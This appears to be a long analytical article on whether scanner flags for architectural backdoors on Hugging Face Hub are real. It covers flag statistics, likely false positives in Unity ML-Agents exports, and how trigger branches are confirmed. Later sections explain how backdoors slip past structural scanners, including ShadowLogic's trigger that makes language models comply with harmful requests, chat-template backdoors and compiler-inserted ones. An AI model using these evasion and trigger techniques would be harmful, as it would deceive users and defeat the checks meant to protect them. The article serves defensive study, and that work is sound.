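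The 51,700 models that Guardian flagged are 3.7% of the total if Protect AI uses "models" to mean repositories, or 1.2% if it means versions. Repositories seem more likely, because the public database lists its results by repository and Palo Alto Networks' *Reporting New Threats* calls those entries "models".

Both percentages use the wrong denominator for architectural backdoors, because Guardian's two codes for them apply only to ONNX and SavedModel files, which are a small part of the Hub. When Ali and Case ran ModelShield on 145,000 models in spring 2026, only 3.1% were ONNX models, and TensorFlow and Keras together made up 0.8%. If 1,000 repositories had the ONNX flag, they would be 0.07% of the 1.41 million repositories. But if 3.1% of repositories contained ONNX models, the 1,000 would be 2.3% of the roughly 43,700 that did.

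A file can also count as scanned when no scanner could examine it. Digregorio and colleagues uploaded two working attacks in Skops, a format for models made with the scikit-learn library. None of the Hub's scanners supported Skops, and the Hub labelled both files "Safe".

### How the totals became a count of backdoors

The Turing Institute survey, *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning*, cites Protect AI's totals as real-world evidence of the threat. According to its introduction, Guardian flagged the 352,000 issues "for architectural-backdoor–like sub-graphs". Protect AI's update doesn't support this, since it describes the issues only as unsafe or suspicious and discusses many other threats.

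The mix of formats also makes the reading implausible. If ONNX, TensorFlow and Keras models made up 3.9% of the 1.41 million repositories, there would be about 55,000 of them, and Guardian would have had to flag 94% to reach 51,700. This check is rough because Ali and Case's models came from three platforms and were a year newer, and because one repository can hold several formats. But even if there were several times as many such repositories, Guardian would have had to flag a large share of them.

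The survey later describes Guardian's findings more carefully, as "suspicious architectural backdoors rather than confirmed exploits". This corrects the impression that someone had shown the backdoors to work, but not the number, because many of the 352,000 issues have nothing to do with a model's architecture.

Something similar happened to an earlier count. In January 2024, Protect AI's *Taking Security at Face Value* reported that 3,354 models on the Hub used functions that "can execute arbitrary code". Axios' *New tool will scan AI models for malware* (2024) said these models "had malicious code". A model with a harmless Lambda layer would fit the first description but not the second.

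The Next Web (2026) repeated the April 2025 totals thirteen months later, in an article arguing that the problem of malicious models on the Hub "has scaled". It also described the 4.47 million versions as "more than four million models". A total from one date can't show growth, and this one mixes malicious files with files that merely have a risky feature.

### Repeated checkpoints and copied templates

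Even a separate total for PAIT-ONNX-200 would probably overstate the number of different suspicious designs, because people upload the same design many times. For example, training software often saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model at successive stages with different weights but usually the same graph.

Suppose that someone exports ten checkpoints to ONNX and adds them to a repository one at a time, and that each graph contains the same flagged path. The final version of the repository has ten flagged files. Adding up the flagged files in all ten versions gives

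1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55

even though there is only one design. Protect AI doesn't explain whether it would count one issue here, or ten, or 55. Guardian had scanned an average of 3.2 versions per repository by April 2025, so the choice could make a large difference.

Templates can multiply flags across repositories. In October 2024, Guardian gave PAIT-ONNX-200 flags to two repositories within 13 hours, according to Palo Alto Networks' *crowbarmassage / ppo-Pyramids* and *dyingc / ppo-SnowballTarget*. Pyramids and SnowballTarget are small practice games for training agents with Unity's ML-Agents toolkit, and PPO is a common training method. People who do the same exercise with the same export tool may well end up with nearly identical graphs, though the database entries don't include the graphs needed to check this. If the tool added a path that matched Guardian's rule, a thousand learners could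 produce a thousand flags without choosing to add the path.

Copies still matter if the design really is malicious, because each one can reach new users. So researchers would need to know both the number of distinct designs and the number of copies.

### What other scans counted

Several other scans of the Hub have produced totals that look comparable with Guardian's. Each measured something different.

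| Scan | What it covered | What it counted | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guardian, to April 2025 | 1.41 million repositories | Models with any unsafe or suspicious issue | 51,700 | 3.7%, if "models" means repositories |
| ModelScan, to January 2024 | Over 400,000 models | Models with functions that can run code | 3,354 | About 0.8% |
| Hugging Face's own scan, 2024 | 13,466 files saved by unsafe methods | Files with a Hugging Face flag | 5,137 | 38% |
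| MalHug, 2024 | Over 705,000 models | Malicious models | 91 | About 0.01% |
| Düzgün's scan, November 2026 | 3,273,389 repositories | Malicious models | 5 | About 0.0002% |

Guardian's share is more than four times ModelScan's, but Guardian covers more formats and more kinds of threat, so the difference doesn't mean that the Hub became more dangerous. Differences in coverage also explain most of the disagreement between ModelScan and Hugging Face, which had not marked 1,347 of the 3,354 models as unsafe. Hugging Face's scan read only pickle files at the time, while ModelScan also looked for Keras Lambda layers and custom TensorFlow operators.

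The 38% in the table comes from Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli (2024), *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks*. They started with files whose format allows an attack and checked how many Hugging Face had flagged. The other 8,329 had no flag, again mainly because the scan covered only pickle and related formats. The 38% is therefore the share of these risky files that the scan flagged, and it doesn't measure how many were malicious.

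Counts of malicious models are far lower. Ali and Case report that MalHug, a tool that analyses suspicious code from model files and dataset-loading scripts, found roughly one malicious model in every 7,700. Düzgün found five in the whole Hub. The main campaign hid a Windows remote-control program at the end of files in GGUF, a format for running language models on one's own computer. Neither figure is an estimate of how common architectural backdoors are, because MalHug looks for harmful code, and Düzgün's five models contained either malware or instructions hidden in a language model's chat template, the text that formats each prompt.

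### From flags to backdoors

The base-rate problem with malicious pickle files also applies to backdoors. If backdoors are rare, even a fairly accurate scanner can flag many more files than contain one. Protect AI's update gives no error rates for Guardian's backdoor rules, so the numbers in this example are invented. Of 100,000 files, 10 contain a backdoor, and the scanner catches 9 of them. It also flags 2% of the 99,990 clean files, or about 2,000. Only 9 of its 2,009 flags are correct, which is 0.4%. Counting every flag as a backdoor would overstate the number of backdoors by a factor of about 200.

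Rates this low occur in practice. Only 1.4% of the flags from the four file scanners in Ali and Case's comparison were correct. The scanners were flagging code execution, where a reviewer can often tell what the code would do by reading it.

One might hope to work backwards from the share of files that a scanner flags, q, to the share that contain a backdoor, m. If the scanner flags a share s of the backdoored files and a share f of the clean ones, then

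m = (q − f) / (s − f)

In the invented example q is 2.009%, and the formula correctly returns 10 backdoored files in 100,000, but only because f, the false-alarm rate, is known exactly. If researchers thought f was 1.9% when it was really 2%, they would estimate about 124 backdoored files, and if they thought it was 2.1%, they would get a negative number. When backdoors are this rare, a tiny error in f can throw the estimate off by more than the true number of backdoored files, and scanning more files doesn't help. Somebody has to examine a sample of the files.

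### A study that could estimate prevalence

*After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) is a study of this kind on agent skills from ClawHub, the public registry for the AI agent OpenClaw. Three automated scanners disagreed about 23,702 of the 61,990 skills they had all covered. No scanner's verdict could be assumed correct, so the researchers needed human judgements to compare the scanners with.

They first narrowed the registry to 276 skills whose exact files they could recover. They then drew a random sample of 180, with 80 skills that at least one scanner had flagged and 100 that none had. Two reviewers with experience in software security judged each skill independently, without seeing the scanners' results, and then resolved their disagreements. They decided that 69 of the 180 deserved a flag, meaning a concern serious enough for human review but not necessarily malice.

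Because the sample didn't have the same proportions as the 276 skills, Xiong and Zhang weighted each sampled skill by the number of skills its group represented. They estimated that the scanners had caught between 22% and 61% of the skills that deserved a flag. They could measure the misses only because the sample included unflagged skills. The estimates apply to the 276 skills, not to the whole registry.

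A similar study of architectural backdoors could start from a dated list of every public ONNX and SavedModel file on the Hub. Palo Alto Networks' database would show which repositories Guardian had flagged. The researchers would group files with identical graphs, ignoring the weights, so that a thousand copies of one exercise counted as one design. They would also record each design's downloads, because the share of designs with a backdoor may differ greatly from the share of downloads that go to those designs. On ClawHub, the most popular tenth of skills received 47% of all downloads.

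Reviewers who didn't know which designs the scan had flagged would then trace any unexplained path, look for an input that activated it and test whether the model's output changed. Some cases would remain unresolved, and the researchers should report them separately. Counting them all as harmless would give the lowest estimate of prevalence, and counting them all as backdoors would give the highest.

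The unflagged designs would make the estimate unstable. If a scanner flagged 2,000 of 100,000 designs, and reviewers examined 400 of the flagged ones and 1,000 of the rest, each flagged design in the sample would stand for 5 designs and each unflagged one for 98. If the reviewers confirmed two backdoors among the flagged designs and none among the rest, the estimate would be 10 backdoors in all, and the scanner would appear to have caught every one. A single confirmed backdoor among the unflagged designs would raise the estimate to 108 and cut the scanner's apparent catch rate to 9%. Researchers could reduce this instability by sampling more heavily from unflagged graphs that compare the raw input with stored numbers. Xiong and Zhang did something similar when they made sure to include skills with different levels of access to the user's computer.

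Finding no backdoors would also put an upper limit on the share of flags that are correct. If none of n randomly chosen flagged designs contains a backdoor, that share is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. Clearing 300 designs would therefore put it below 1%, which might be enough for a hobbyist to ignore the label. The cheque-reading bank would need about 15,000 flagged designs without a backdoor, because for the bank, investigating is worthwhile if more than one flag in 5,000 is correct.

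All of this assumes that reviewers recognise a backdoor when they examine one, and participants in the two small code-review studies mostly didn't. Researchers could measure how many backdoors reviewers miss by secretly adding graphs with known backdoors to the sample. If the reviewers found 60 of 100 planted backdoors, the researchers could adjust their prevalence estimate upwards. The adjustment would be reliable only if the backdoors on the Hub were about as hard to find as the planted ones.

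## Whether flagged files contain working backdoors

Researchers who plant a backdoor in a sample already know its trigger. For a flagged file from the Hub, they would have to establish five things:

1. A suspicious pattern is present. The graph contains nodes that match a structural signature.
2. The branch can be reached. At least one input that the model could receive in real use makes the branch affect the output.
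3. Someone has found a trigger. They can name an input, or a condition on inputs, that activates the branch.
4. The output changes in a way an attacker would want. For example, a model that reads cheques reports a larger amount.
5. There is evidence of intent. Somebody added the branch to harm or deceive the model's users.

A backdoor is confirmed once someone has shown a trigger and the change in output it causes. Users may not need to know whether anyone planted it deliberately. A bank shouldn't rely on a model that misreads specially marked cheques, even if the fault is accidental.

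Guardian's label "Suspicious" means only that a pattern is present. But Palo Alto Networks, in explaining the label, states that the flagged model contains a backdoor, and that a backdoor "means that an attacker has modified the architecture". The shape of a graph can't establish that intent.

### Recovering a trigger from the graph

HiddenLayer's red-pixel ResNet is a good example of confirming a backdoor because its trigger is easy to read. An analyst with the file but not HiddenLayer's explanation would see that the suspicious branch compares each colour channel with a stored threshold. To convert those thresholds to pixel values in the original picture, the analyst has to reverse the rescaling applied to each image.

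Wickens and colleagues published the code for that rescaling. If p is a colour value from 0 to 255, the model receives

z = (p/255 − μ) / σ

where μ is the average for that colour in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and σ is its standard deviation, a measure of how much the values vary. A threshold t in the graph therefore corresponds to the colour value

p = 255 × (μ + σ × t)

| Colour | μ | σ | Condition in the graph | Colour value at the threshold | Whole values that pass |
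|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.485 | 0.229 | Above 2.15 | 249.2 | 250 to 255 |
| Green | 0.456 | 0.224 | Below −2.0 | 2.04 | 0, 1 and 2 |
| Blue | 0.406 | 0.225 | Below −1.79 | 0.83 | 0 |

Only 18 of the 16.8 million possible colours pass all three comparisons.

The same formula shows whether an image can reach the branch. The highest red value, 255, becomes about 2.25 after rescaling. If the threshold were 2.3 instead of 2.15, no ordinary image could activate the branch, but the graph would have the same shape and a signature that ignored constants would still match it.

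To test the branch, the analyst can take a photograph of a hammer, already resized to the model's 224 by 224 pixels, and change one pixel to pure red. The model's output should change from "hammer" to "tench". A stricter test compares two images that differ by a single unit of red in one pixel. With green and blue at 0, a red value of 249 becomes 2.146 after normalization, too low to activate the branch, while 250 becomes 2.163, which is high enough. The difference is invisible to the eye and would rarely change an ordinary classifier's output. If this model's output switches to "tench" at exactly that point in many different photographs, and stops doing so when the analyst disconnects the branch, the backdoor is confirmed.

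The red pixel has to reach the model intact. Resizing a large photograph blends neighbouring pixels, and JPEG compression can shift their colours slightly, so a single pure red pixel may arrive as a duller one. A larger square, like HiddenLayer's, is more reliable.

The analyst should also read the constants from the file instead of relying on a description. Wickens and colleagues write that they gave the constant that changes the answer a value of 0, but adding a multiple of zero would leave the scores unchanged. They presumably mean that the constant favours class 0, the tench.

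Random testing could find this backdoor. If every colour value in an image is random, each pixel has about a 1 in 932,000 chance of being one of the 18 colours. The image has 50,176 pixels, so about one random image in 19 would activate the branch, and a batch of 100 would include at least one such image 99.5% of the time. A trigger that required one of the same 18 colours in one specific position, like the red pixel in JFrog's example, would appear in only about one random image in 932,000, though an analyst might still be able to read the position and colour from the graph.

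A harmless side path may have no trigger condition for an analyst to recover. For example, the resizing path in the photo enlarger described earlier contains no threshold and affects every picture. Disconnecting it would spoil all the results, not just those for a few special inputs, so the analyst would find no trigger.

Guardian's October 2024 flag on the repository uwg/upscaler may be a case like this, since the name suggests a model that enlarges images. But this is a guess, because Protect AI's entry doesn't identify the file or the nodes that matched.

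### Flagged agents from Unity's ML-Agents

The best evidence for a harmless explanation comes from ML-Agents, Unity's toolkit for training agents in games. The toolkit exports trained agents as ONNX files, and the Hub marks many of these files as suspicious. The Turing Institute survey, *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning*, cites SoccerTwos.onnx, an agent for a two-a-side football game, which Guardian flagged as containing an architectural backdoor. Several repositories contain a file with that name, and the survey doesn't identify which repository its example came from.

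Thomas Simonini, a Hugging Face employee, uploaded one of them to the Hugging Face repository *ML-Agents-SoccerTwos-Bad*. The Hub marks the file "Suspicious". "Bad" in the repository's name probably describes how the agent plays.

The Hugging Face repository *poca-SoccerTwos* contains five ONNX checkpoints from a single training run, and the Hub marks all five as suspicious. It marks the PyTorch checkpoints from the same run as safe. According to the step counts in the file names, the agent trained for 1.56 million steps between the first and last ONNX checkpoints. That training would have changed its weights but normally not its graph, so the graph probably triggered the flags.

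Hugging Face also labels files in other people's exports as suspicious: two in *Unit-7*, five in one user's *ppo-SnowballTarget*, one in *PyramidsTraining-ppo* and nine in another SoccerTwos repository. These labels don't include a code, but the Pyramids and SnowballTarget flags in Palo Alto Networks' database were both PAIT-ONNX-200.

Hugging Face's course on reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) helps explain why so many similar files exist. *Hands-on* asks learners who want a certificate to upload their trained ML-Agents models to the Hub, with no minimum result. The football unit in the *Deep RL Course documentation* also requires an upload, and uses a tool called AI vs. AI to match agents on the Hub against one another and rank them.

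It is very unlikely that all these learners independently planted backdoors. A shared cause is more plausible, either a harmless feature of the toolkit or a backdoor that someone put into it. Unity publishes the toolkit's code, so outsiders can look for both.

One candidate is a feature called action masking. The export code on Unity's Chinese site gives each model an input named `action_masks`, separate from what the agent observes. Unity's *Class DiscreteActionMasker* explains that a game can use a mask to forbid certain moves, such as walking into a wall. The mask contains a 1 for each allowed move and a 0 for each blocked one. Unity's code combines it with the network's scores as follows:

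s′ = s × m − 100,000,000 × (1 − m)

Here s is the network's score for a move and m is the mask value. If m is 1, the score doesn't change. If m is 0, the score becomes −100 million, so the agent will effectively never choose the move.

For example, suppose the network gives three moves the scores 2.0, 0.5 and 1.0. The agent would choose them with probabilities of about 63%, 14% and 23%. If the game blocks the second move, the probabilities become 73%, 0% and 27%.

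The mask affects the output without passing through any trained layer, so it is a parallel path of the kind Palo Alto Networks describes. It also resembles HiddenLayer's ResNet backdoor, where a 0 or 1 decides whether a constant changes the final scores. In a game where every move is always allowed, the mask contains only 1s, so the path has no effect in normal play.

The idea that this path caused the flags is an inference, because Palo Alto Networks hasn't published its rule or the nodes that matched. The copy of the code on Unity's Chinese site may also differ from the versions these learners used.

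Some unflagged ML-Agents exports support the inference. Unity's code applies masks only to discrete actions, where the agent chooses from a list of moves. Continuous actions, such as how far to turn a joint, depend on the network alone. Huggy, a simulated dog, walks by moving its leg joints, so it probably uses continuous actions. The Hub marks Huggy's ONNX files as safe in two repositories named *ppo-Huggy*, one from the Industrial Artificial Intelligence Centre and one from another user. The agents in the football, pyramid and snowball games choose from short lists of moves.

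This comparison makes some other explanations less likely. For example, ML-Agents adds a version number and a memory size to every model's outputs, so those outputs alone can't explain why the Hub flags only some exports. But masking isn't the only possible explanation, because discrete and continuous models also differ in how they select a random action. Checking the labels on more of Unity's games would help, and Palo Alto Networks could settle the question by naming the nodes that matched.

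If masking is the cause, Guardian's rule must be fairly broad. The masking calculation uses only multiplication, addition and subtraction. A rule that also required a comparison with a constant, as some versions of the illustrative rule did, wouldn't match it.

The masking path can be reached, and an input mask that blocks every move except one forces the agent to make that move. But the game's own software sets the mask, its effect is documented, and anyone who could tamper with it would probably already control the game. To call the path a backdoor, an analyst would need to find an undocumented effect and an input that an attacker could realistically supply.

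### Minish Lab's text models

Minish Lab told hugging-joe that the flag on its text model potion-base-8M was a false positive. This model would be easier to test than most because it is static, meaning that it stores one list of numbers for each token and essentially averages the lists for all the tokens in a text. An outsider could calculate that average separately and compare it with the ONNX file's output. A related Minish Lab model, potion-science-8M, also has one suspicious file and includes its weights in safetensors format, so the calculation wouldn't have to rely on the ONNX file.

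If the model had a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, a computer could test each one separately in 30,000 short runs. Any token for which the two results clearly differed would be a possible trigger. But a backdoor might need two particular tokens in the right order, and there are 900 million ordered pairs. Longer trigger phrases would be impossible to test exhaustively, so matching results would reduce the suspicion without removing it.

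Minish Lab's guess that the model's unusual calculation caused the flag is plausible. A model that only looks up numbers and averages them may have no convolutions or matrix multiplications. If a scanner counted only those operations as main layers, every path through the model would appear to bypass the main layers. The need to leave out padding could also have caused the flag.

These explanations don't explain why the Hub marks the ONNX file in *M2V_base_glove_subword*, another static model from The Minish Lab, as safe. The two models may have different graphs, or Guardian may have scanned them under different versions of its rule. Comparing the graphs would show which operations appear only in the flagged file.

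Palo Alto Networks suggests that publishers of flagged models use their release notes to report "what they did to correct this issue". That advice assumes the model has an issue. A publisher with a false positive could change a harmless model until the label disappeared without making it any safer.

### NVIDIA's robot controller

The flag on NVIDIA's GEAR-SONIC deserves more attention because a working backdoor could make a humanoid robot move dangerously. Palo Alto Networks' entry doesn't identify the flagged file, but one candidate is the motion planner, which takes a command such as "walk" or "crouch" and produces a series of poses for the robot to follow. NVIDIA's *Kinematic Planner ONNX Model Reference* describes the planner in enough detail to suggest several ordinary reasons for a flag.

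The planner has 11 inputs, and the values of some of them change how it works:

| Input | Documented condition | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Target speed | Above 0 | Replaces the normal speed for the chosen movement |
| Height | 0 or more | Selects the stored pose closest to that height |
| Specific-target flag | Equal to 1 | Replaces the planned position and heading with supplied ones |
| Movement direction | Length below 0.00001 | Uses the direction the robot is facing instead |

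In the graph, these conditions would probably appear as comparisons with constants, followed by operations that select between two values. The planner also has a library of stored poses. It blends the robot's recent poses into the first four frames of its output to smooth the movement. This blending may let the input reach the output without passing through the trained motion model.

A structural scanner could reasonably flag this combination as suspicious. The documentation describes a normal purpose for each feature, but it can't show that any of them caused the flag, because the scanner may have matched one of the repository's six other ONNX files. A good reason for four comparisons also doesn't rule out a fifth with a hidden purpose.

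A reviewer could list every comparison in the planner's graph and match each one to a documented feature. Any comparison without a match would need an explanation, and its constants might reveal a trigger. The reviewer could also test the planner on NVIDIA's file of example inputs and expected outputs, but a backdoored planner would probably pass this test unless one of the inputs contained the trigger.

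Strange output in a test wouldn't be enough to confirm a backdoor. The planner has 11 inputs, and the surrounding C++ software manages five of them. NVIDIA warns that some input combinations are invalid and that this software handles them. A reviewer who bypassed the software could make the planner produce a bad movement that no operator or attacker could cause during normal use. To show that a suspicious branch is a practical danger, the reviewer would have to reach it through the complete system.

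### The lack of public confirmation

According to the Turing Institute's July 2025 survey, "no public analysis has yet demonstrated" that the flagged branches can be triggered in practice. A web search in December 2026 found no later demonstration for a flagged model in ordinary use, but a single search could easily miss a technical blog post or a discussion on the Hub.

The public records for ML-Agents, Minish Lab and GEAR-SONIC include labels, source code and documentation, but no published attempt to activate the flagged branch. These files are therefore mostly untested, so the lack of a confirmed case is weaker evidence of safety than it would be if many analysts had tested flagged files and found nothing.

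The survey refers to "recent forensic scans" of harmless architectures that gained dormant sub-graphs when someone exported them with tampered software. But that passage doesn't identify a file or a trigger, and the presence of a dormant sub-graph doesn't establish that a file contains a working backdoor.

The survey's list of real-world incidents also includes structural backdoors in a 2024 round of TrojAI, a US government research programme. TrojAI's organisers put backdoors into models to test detection methods, so this entry isn't evidence of attacks on the public.

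### Demonstration files on the Hub

Some files on the Hub have a trigger because their publishers made them as demonstrations. Hugging Face's *ONNX Triggered Classifier PoC* (proof of concept) contains a small classifier with what its description calls a "hidden trigger branch". The description says the model should choose class 0 for a clean input of 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.40, and class 1 if the first two numbers are changed to 0.99. The publisher supplies a short program that runs both inputs, so anyone can check the result.

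Those two runs alone wouldn't prove that the file has a backdoor, because changing two of the four input numbers by so much could also change an ordinary classifier's answer. The analyst would need to find the branch in the graph and repeat the test with it disconnected. Testing values between the two inputs could also show whether the answer changes at a fixed threshold, though ordinary classifiers have boundaries between classes too.

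Other demonstrations come with less information. Hugging Face's *Insecure-Model-Examples / backdoor.onnx* is a 44.7-megabyte file uploaded with the note "Add Architectural model". The file and repository names make its purpose fairly clear but don't identify a trigger, which an analyst would have to recover from the graph, as with HiddenLayer's ResNet.

Bug bounties give people another reason to upload such files. The bounty programme huntr, which Palo Alto Networks' scan database links to, pays researchers for reporting new threats in model files. Hugging Face's *Gated security PoC artifact* describes an ONNX file uploaded for a huntr report. Only the assigned reviewer may open the file, and the details are in the private report, so outsiders can't tell whether it contains an architectural backdoor or another kind of flaw.

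A demonstration file may contain a working backdoor and could cause harm if someone used it by mistake. But its publisher has labelled it as a test, so it isn't evidence that attackers are hiding backdoors in models that people want to use. Researchers who count confirmed backdoors should report demonstrations separately, because otherwise a larger bounty could make the Hub look more dangerous by attracting more test files.

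## What structural signatures miss

Demonstration files are also useful for measuring false negatives, because their makers know that a scanner should flag them. But nobody seems to have published such a measurement for the rules on the Hub. Palo Alto Networks' *PAIT ONNX 200* describes the threat and how to respond to a flag, but gives no error rates. A web search in December 2026 found no miss rate from the companies or outside researchers for this rule, its TensorFlow equivalent or JFrog's ONNX category.

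Few models are available for testing what structural signatures miss. According to *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning*, most public benchmarks contain backdoors in training data or weights, and structural backdoors appear only in small, ad hoc collections. The closest evidence concerns code-execution threats. Ali and Case tested file scanners on the 29 published evasion variants that their own tool, ModelShield, had detected, and no scanner caught them all. That doesn't give a miss rate for graph rules, but the designs of known backdoors show several ways such rules can fail.

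### Backdoors without a separate path

Langford and colleagues distinguish three routes that a signal can take from the trigger detector to the point where it changes the answer:

- A separate path runs beside the network's main computation. HiddenLayer's red-pixel backdoor uses one.
- A shared path runs through the network's own layers. For example, a detector could spoil the image before the first layer whenever the trigger is present. The network would then process the spoiled image in the normal way.
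- An interleaved path passes through some layers and bypasses others. It needs several detectors, which together recognise the trigger.

The illustrative path rule described earlier deletes the main layers and checks whether a route still connects the input to the output. It detects the red-pixel backdoor but misses the checkerboard backdoor, whose separate path rejoins the network before some of the trained layers.

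When the scanner deletes the main layers, neither a shared path nor an interleaved path still connects the input to the output. With a shared path, the scanner could still find extra operations before the first layer, but ordinary models often rescale images there. With an interleaved path, each detour may look like a harmless skip connection.

Langford and colleagues suggest checking where a backdoor's trigger detector could be instead of where its signal goes. Few parts of a typical network directly handle data that an attacker could interpret without knowing the final weights. A defender could trace the data through those parts and look for unexplained changes.

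This defence works well for someone who copies an architecture and trains it from scratch. It is weaker for a finished model from the Hub, because the attacker may have seen the final weights and worked out what the intermediate activations mean, in which case the backdoor's trigger detector could be almost anywhere in the network.

### Changing a model's internal values

The backdoor that Briglia and colleagues built for models that handle images and text doesn't fit neatly into one of these categories. They say it follows the idea of a separate path, but it has no dedicated network of its own. It makes one addition at a chosen layer:

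φ′(x) = φ(x) + s × T(x)

Here φ(x) is the list of internal values at that layer, T(x) is about 1 if the trigger word appears in the prompt and 0 otherwise, and s is a fixed list of numbers that pushes the model towards the attacker's goal. Briglia and colleagues calculated s by comparing the model's average internal values on prompts with and without the behaviour they wanted.

In one test, the word "image" was the trigger, meant to make the model refuse harmless questions about pictures. Qwen3-VL refused every triggered question in two test collections, and LLaVA, another vision-language model, refused 98.7% in one and 99.8% in the other. Accuracy on questions without the trigger didn't change. Other versions made the models judge harmful pictures harmless, or name BMW as the maker of other companies' cars.

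The detector reads the prompt directly, and its signal skips the early layers. But the signal joins Qwen3-VL at layer 24 and still passes through the later layers, so a rule that requires a complete bypass wouldn't flag it. A rule that looks for comparisons between the prompt's tokens and a stored number might flag it, but could also flag models that use the same kind of comparison to ignore padding.

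Briglia and colleagues' tests with human reviewers and a runtime detector don't show how Guardian or JFrog's scanner would treat an exported graph with the same addition.

HiddenLayer used a similar method in ONNX files. In *ShadowLogic: Backdoors in Any Whitebox LLM*, Schulz, Kawasaki and Ring added a backdoor to Phi-3 and Llama 3.2. When a secret phrase appears in the prompt, the altered graph changes the models' internal values, which makes the models less likely to refuse harmful requests. The original models complied with none of the harmful test requests. With the phrase in the prompt, the backdoored Phi-3 complied with 62% and Llama 3.2 with 70%.

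The new backdoor goes further than HiddenLayer's 2024 demonstration on Phi-3, which only replaced the model's reply with a fixed message. The new backdoor slowed the models by about 1.2%, roughly 5 milliseconds on a 400-millisecond response, which few users would notice.

Schulz, Kawasaki and Ring say they disguised the trigger logic to resemble normal model functions, but they report no test against a scanner. Their description is also inconsistent. In the introduction, they say ordinary arithmetic replaces the conditional operation, but in the methods section they describe an ONNX "If" node, which a scanner could search for by name. They expect a comparison of the altered graph with a clean one to reveal the added nodes.

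A path rule might also find part of this backdoor. When the trigger appears, the backdoor records it in the model's cache, which exported language models often return as an output. That record could then reach an output without passing through the trained layers, even though the change to the model's answer does pass through them.

*Deep Dive into the Abuse of DL APIs* (2026) argues that scanners on model hubs can recognise known dangerous functions but can't analyse what a graph does as a whole. It proposes extracting the graph from a TensorFlow SavedModel and using a language model to assess the sequence of operations. This could help when each operation is harmless by itself. But the paper is about attacks that misuse TensorFlow's functions, such as those for file access. Operation names reveal more about these attacks than about a backdoor made of multiplication and addition.

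### Logic outside the scanned file

A scanner can also read a graph correctly and miss a backdoor outside it. Briglia and colleagues put theirs in the Python code that defines the model's architecture. Many publishers supply such code with a model's weights, and the user's software runs it when the user allows remote code. Models from Microsoft and Salesforce also need this permission, so a request for it is little reason for suspicion.

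A repository like this may contain no ONNX or SavedModel file, in which case Guardian's two rules for architectural backdoors have nothing to check. If the user later exports the model to ONNX, the extra operations should appear in the graph. A company that scans its own exports could therefore catch a backdoor that a graph scanner on the Hub would miss.

A backdoor can also be placed in a language model's chat template. Templates can contain simple conditions, so an attacker can write one that adds hidden instructions when a trigger appears. To test this for *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026), researchers uploaded several backdoored models in GGUF format to the Hub. They recorded the result for one of them, a version of Phi-4. The Hub completed its security scan of that model and raised no flags. The researchers later removed all the models.

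This is direct evidence that the scanners on the Hub, including Protect AI's and JFrog's, missed a backdoor, but not that their graph rules failed, since the backdoor wasn't in a graph. The paper attributes the miss to a gap between the scanners, none of which was designed to look for malicious logic in a template.

The backdoor may not exist yet when the file is scanned, because a malicious compiler can add it later, while turning the graph into machine code for a particular chip. *ImpNet* (Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this with a modified version of TVM, a widely used compiler for machine-learning models. Its backdoor responded to the trigger every time and had no effect on other inputs.

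If an attacker inserts a backdoor during compilation, a scan of the original ONNX file would correctly find no backdoor, but the user would still run a backdoored model. The added code is hard to find afterwards. In one compiled language model, it took up about 600 lines in a 12,000-line function. Clifford and colleagues consider detection in the compiled file generally impractical unless the defender already knows exactly what the attack looks like.

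Testing the compiled model is unlikely to reveal the backdoor by accident. The image trigger is a faint pattern in a patch of 10 by 10 pixels with three colour values each. Each of the 300 values either matches a reference value or doesn't, which gives 2^300 possible patterns. JPEG compression could disable this trigger. The text trigger, based on the spacing of the word "and", has only 9^7, or about 4.8 million, possible patterns. It doesn't occur in the Wikipedia text the researchers searched, but a defender who knew the type of trigger and its length could try every pattern.

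*Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* describes Protect AI's ONNX and TensorFlow findings as the "first confirmed examples" of backdoors that a compiler or export tool added to public models. This conflicts with the survey's statement that nobody has publicly shown the flagged branches to work. A flag on a finished file also can't show whether the model's designer or a tool added the branch, or which tool it was.

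### Backdoors in the weights

Structural signatures can't detect a backdoor that changes only the weights. In an example from *(A)iSpy* (2026), the attack gives false labels to one group of training examples, so the model learns to misclassify that group. The clean and attacked ONNX files are both 42.65 megabytes, with 49 nodes in the same order and 42 stored arrays of the same shapes.

This attack affects a whole group of inputs and doesn't need a planted trigger. A BadNets backdoor does use a trigger, but it can also leave the graph unchanged. PAIT-ONNX-200 is supposed to find changes in architecture, so missing these attacks isn't a failure. The misses matter because a user may take the absence of a flag to mean that the model has no backdoor of any kind.

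A scanner that also examined the weights could find some of these backdoors, but not all. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that for certain small networks, no efficient test can distinguish a backdoored model from a clean one, even with full access to the architecture, weights and training data. The proof relies on assumptions from cryptography.

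Their main example is a network with one hidden layer, which sorts inputs into two classes according to the sign of

w₁ cos(2π(g₁·x + b₁)) + … + wₘ cos(2π(gₘ·x + bₘ))

where x is the input. Training sets the weights w₁ to wₘ, but the lists of numbers g₁ to gₘ are supposed to be random. The attacker replaces them with lists that look random but contain a hidden pattern. Adding a secret key to the input then shifts almost every cosine by about half a cycle, which reverses its sign. The sum changes sign too, and the model chooses the other class.

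To detect the backdoor, a defender would have to distinguish the attacker's lists from random ones. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that anyone who could do this efficiently could also solve certain problems about lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers believe these problems are hard and base some encryption methods on them. A similar proof for a network with one hidden layer of Relu operations relies on the assumption that finding a faint pattern hidden in random data is hard.

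The proofs by Goldwasser and colleagues don't cover the deep networks that most people download, in which training changes every layer. They also leave open whether these backdoors would survive further training. If the proofs' assumptions hold, no scanner can detect every weight backdoor in every kind of network, but this doesn't show that backdoors in a typical image classifier are undetectable.

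Another of their constructions works with any classifier but is easier to see. It adds a program that checks every input for a valid digital signature, which only someone with the secret key can produce. If the signature is valid, the program changes the model's answer. The construction requires only that secure digital signatures exist. Without the key, even someone who can read the whole model cannot efficiently find an input that activates the backdoor.

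Goldwasser and colleagues run the checking program in parallel with the classifier and don't try to hide it, so a structural signature might flag this backdoor. But an analyst who needed a working trigger could never confirm it, which strengthens the case for warning users before anyone has found one.

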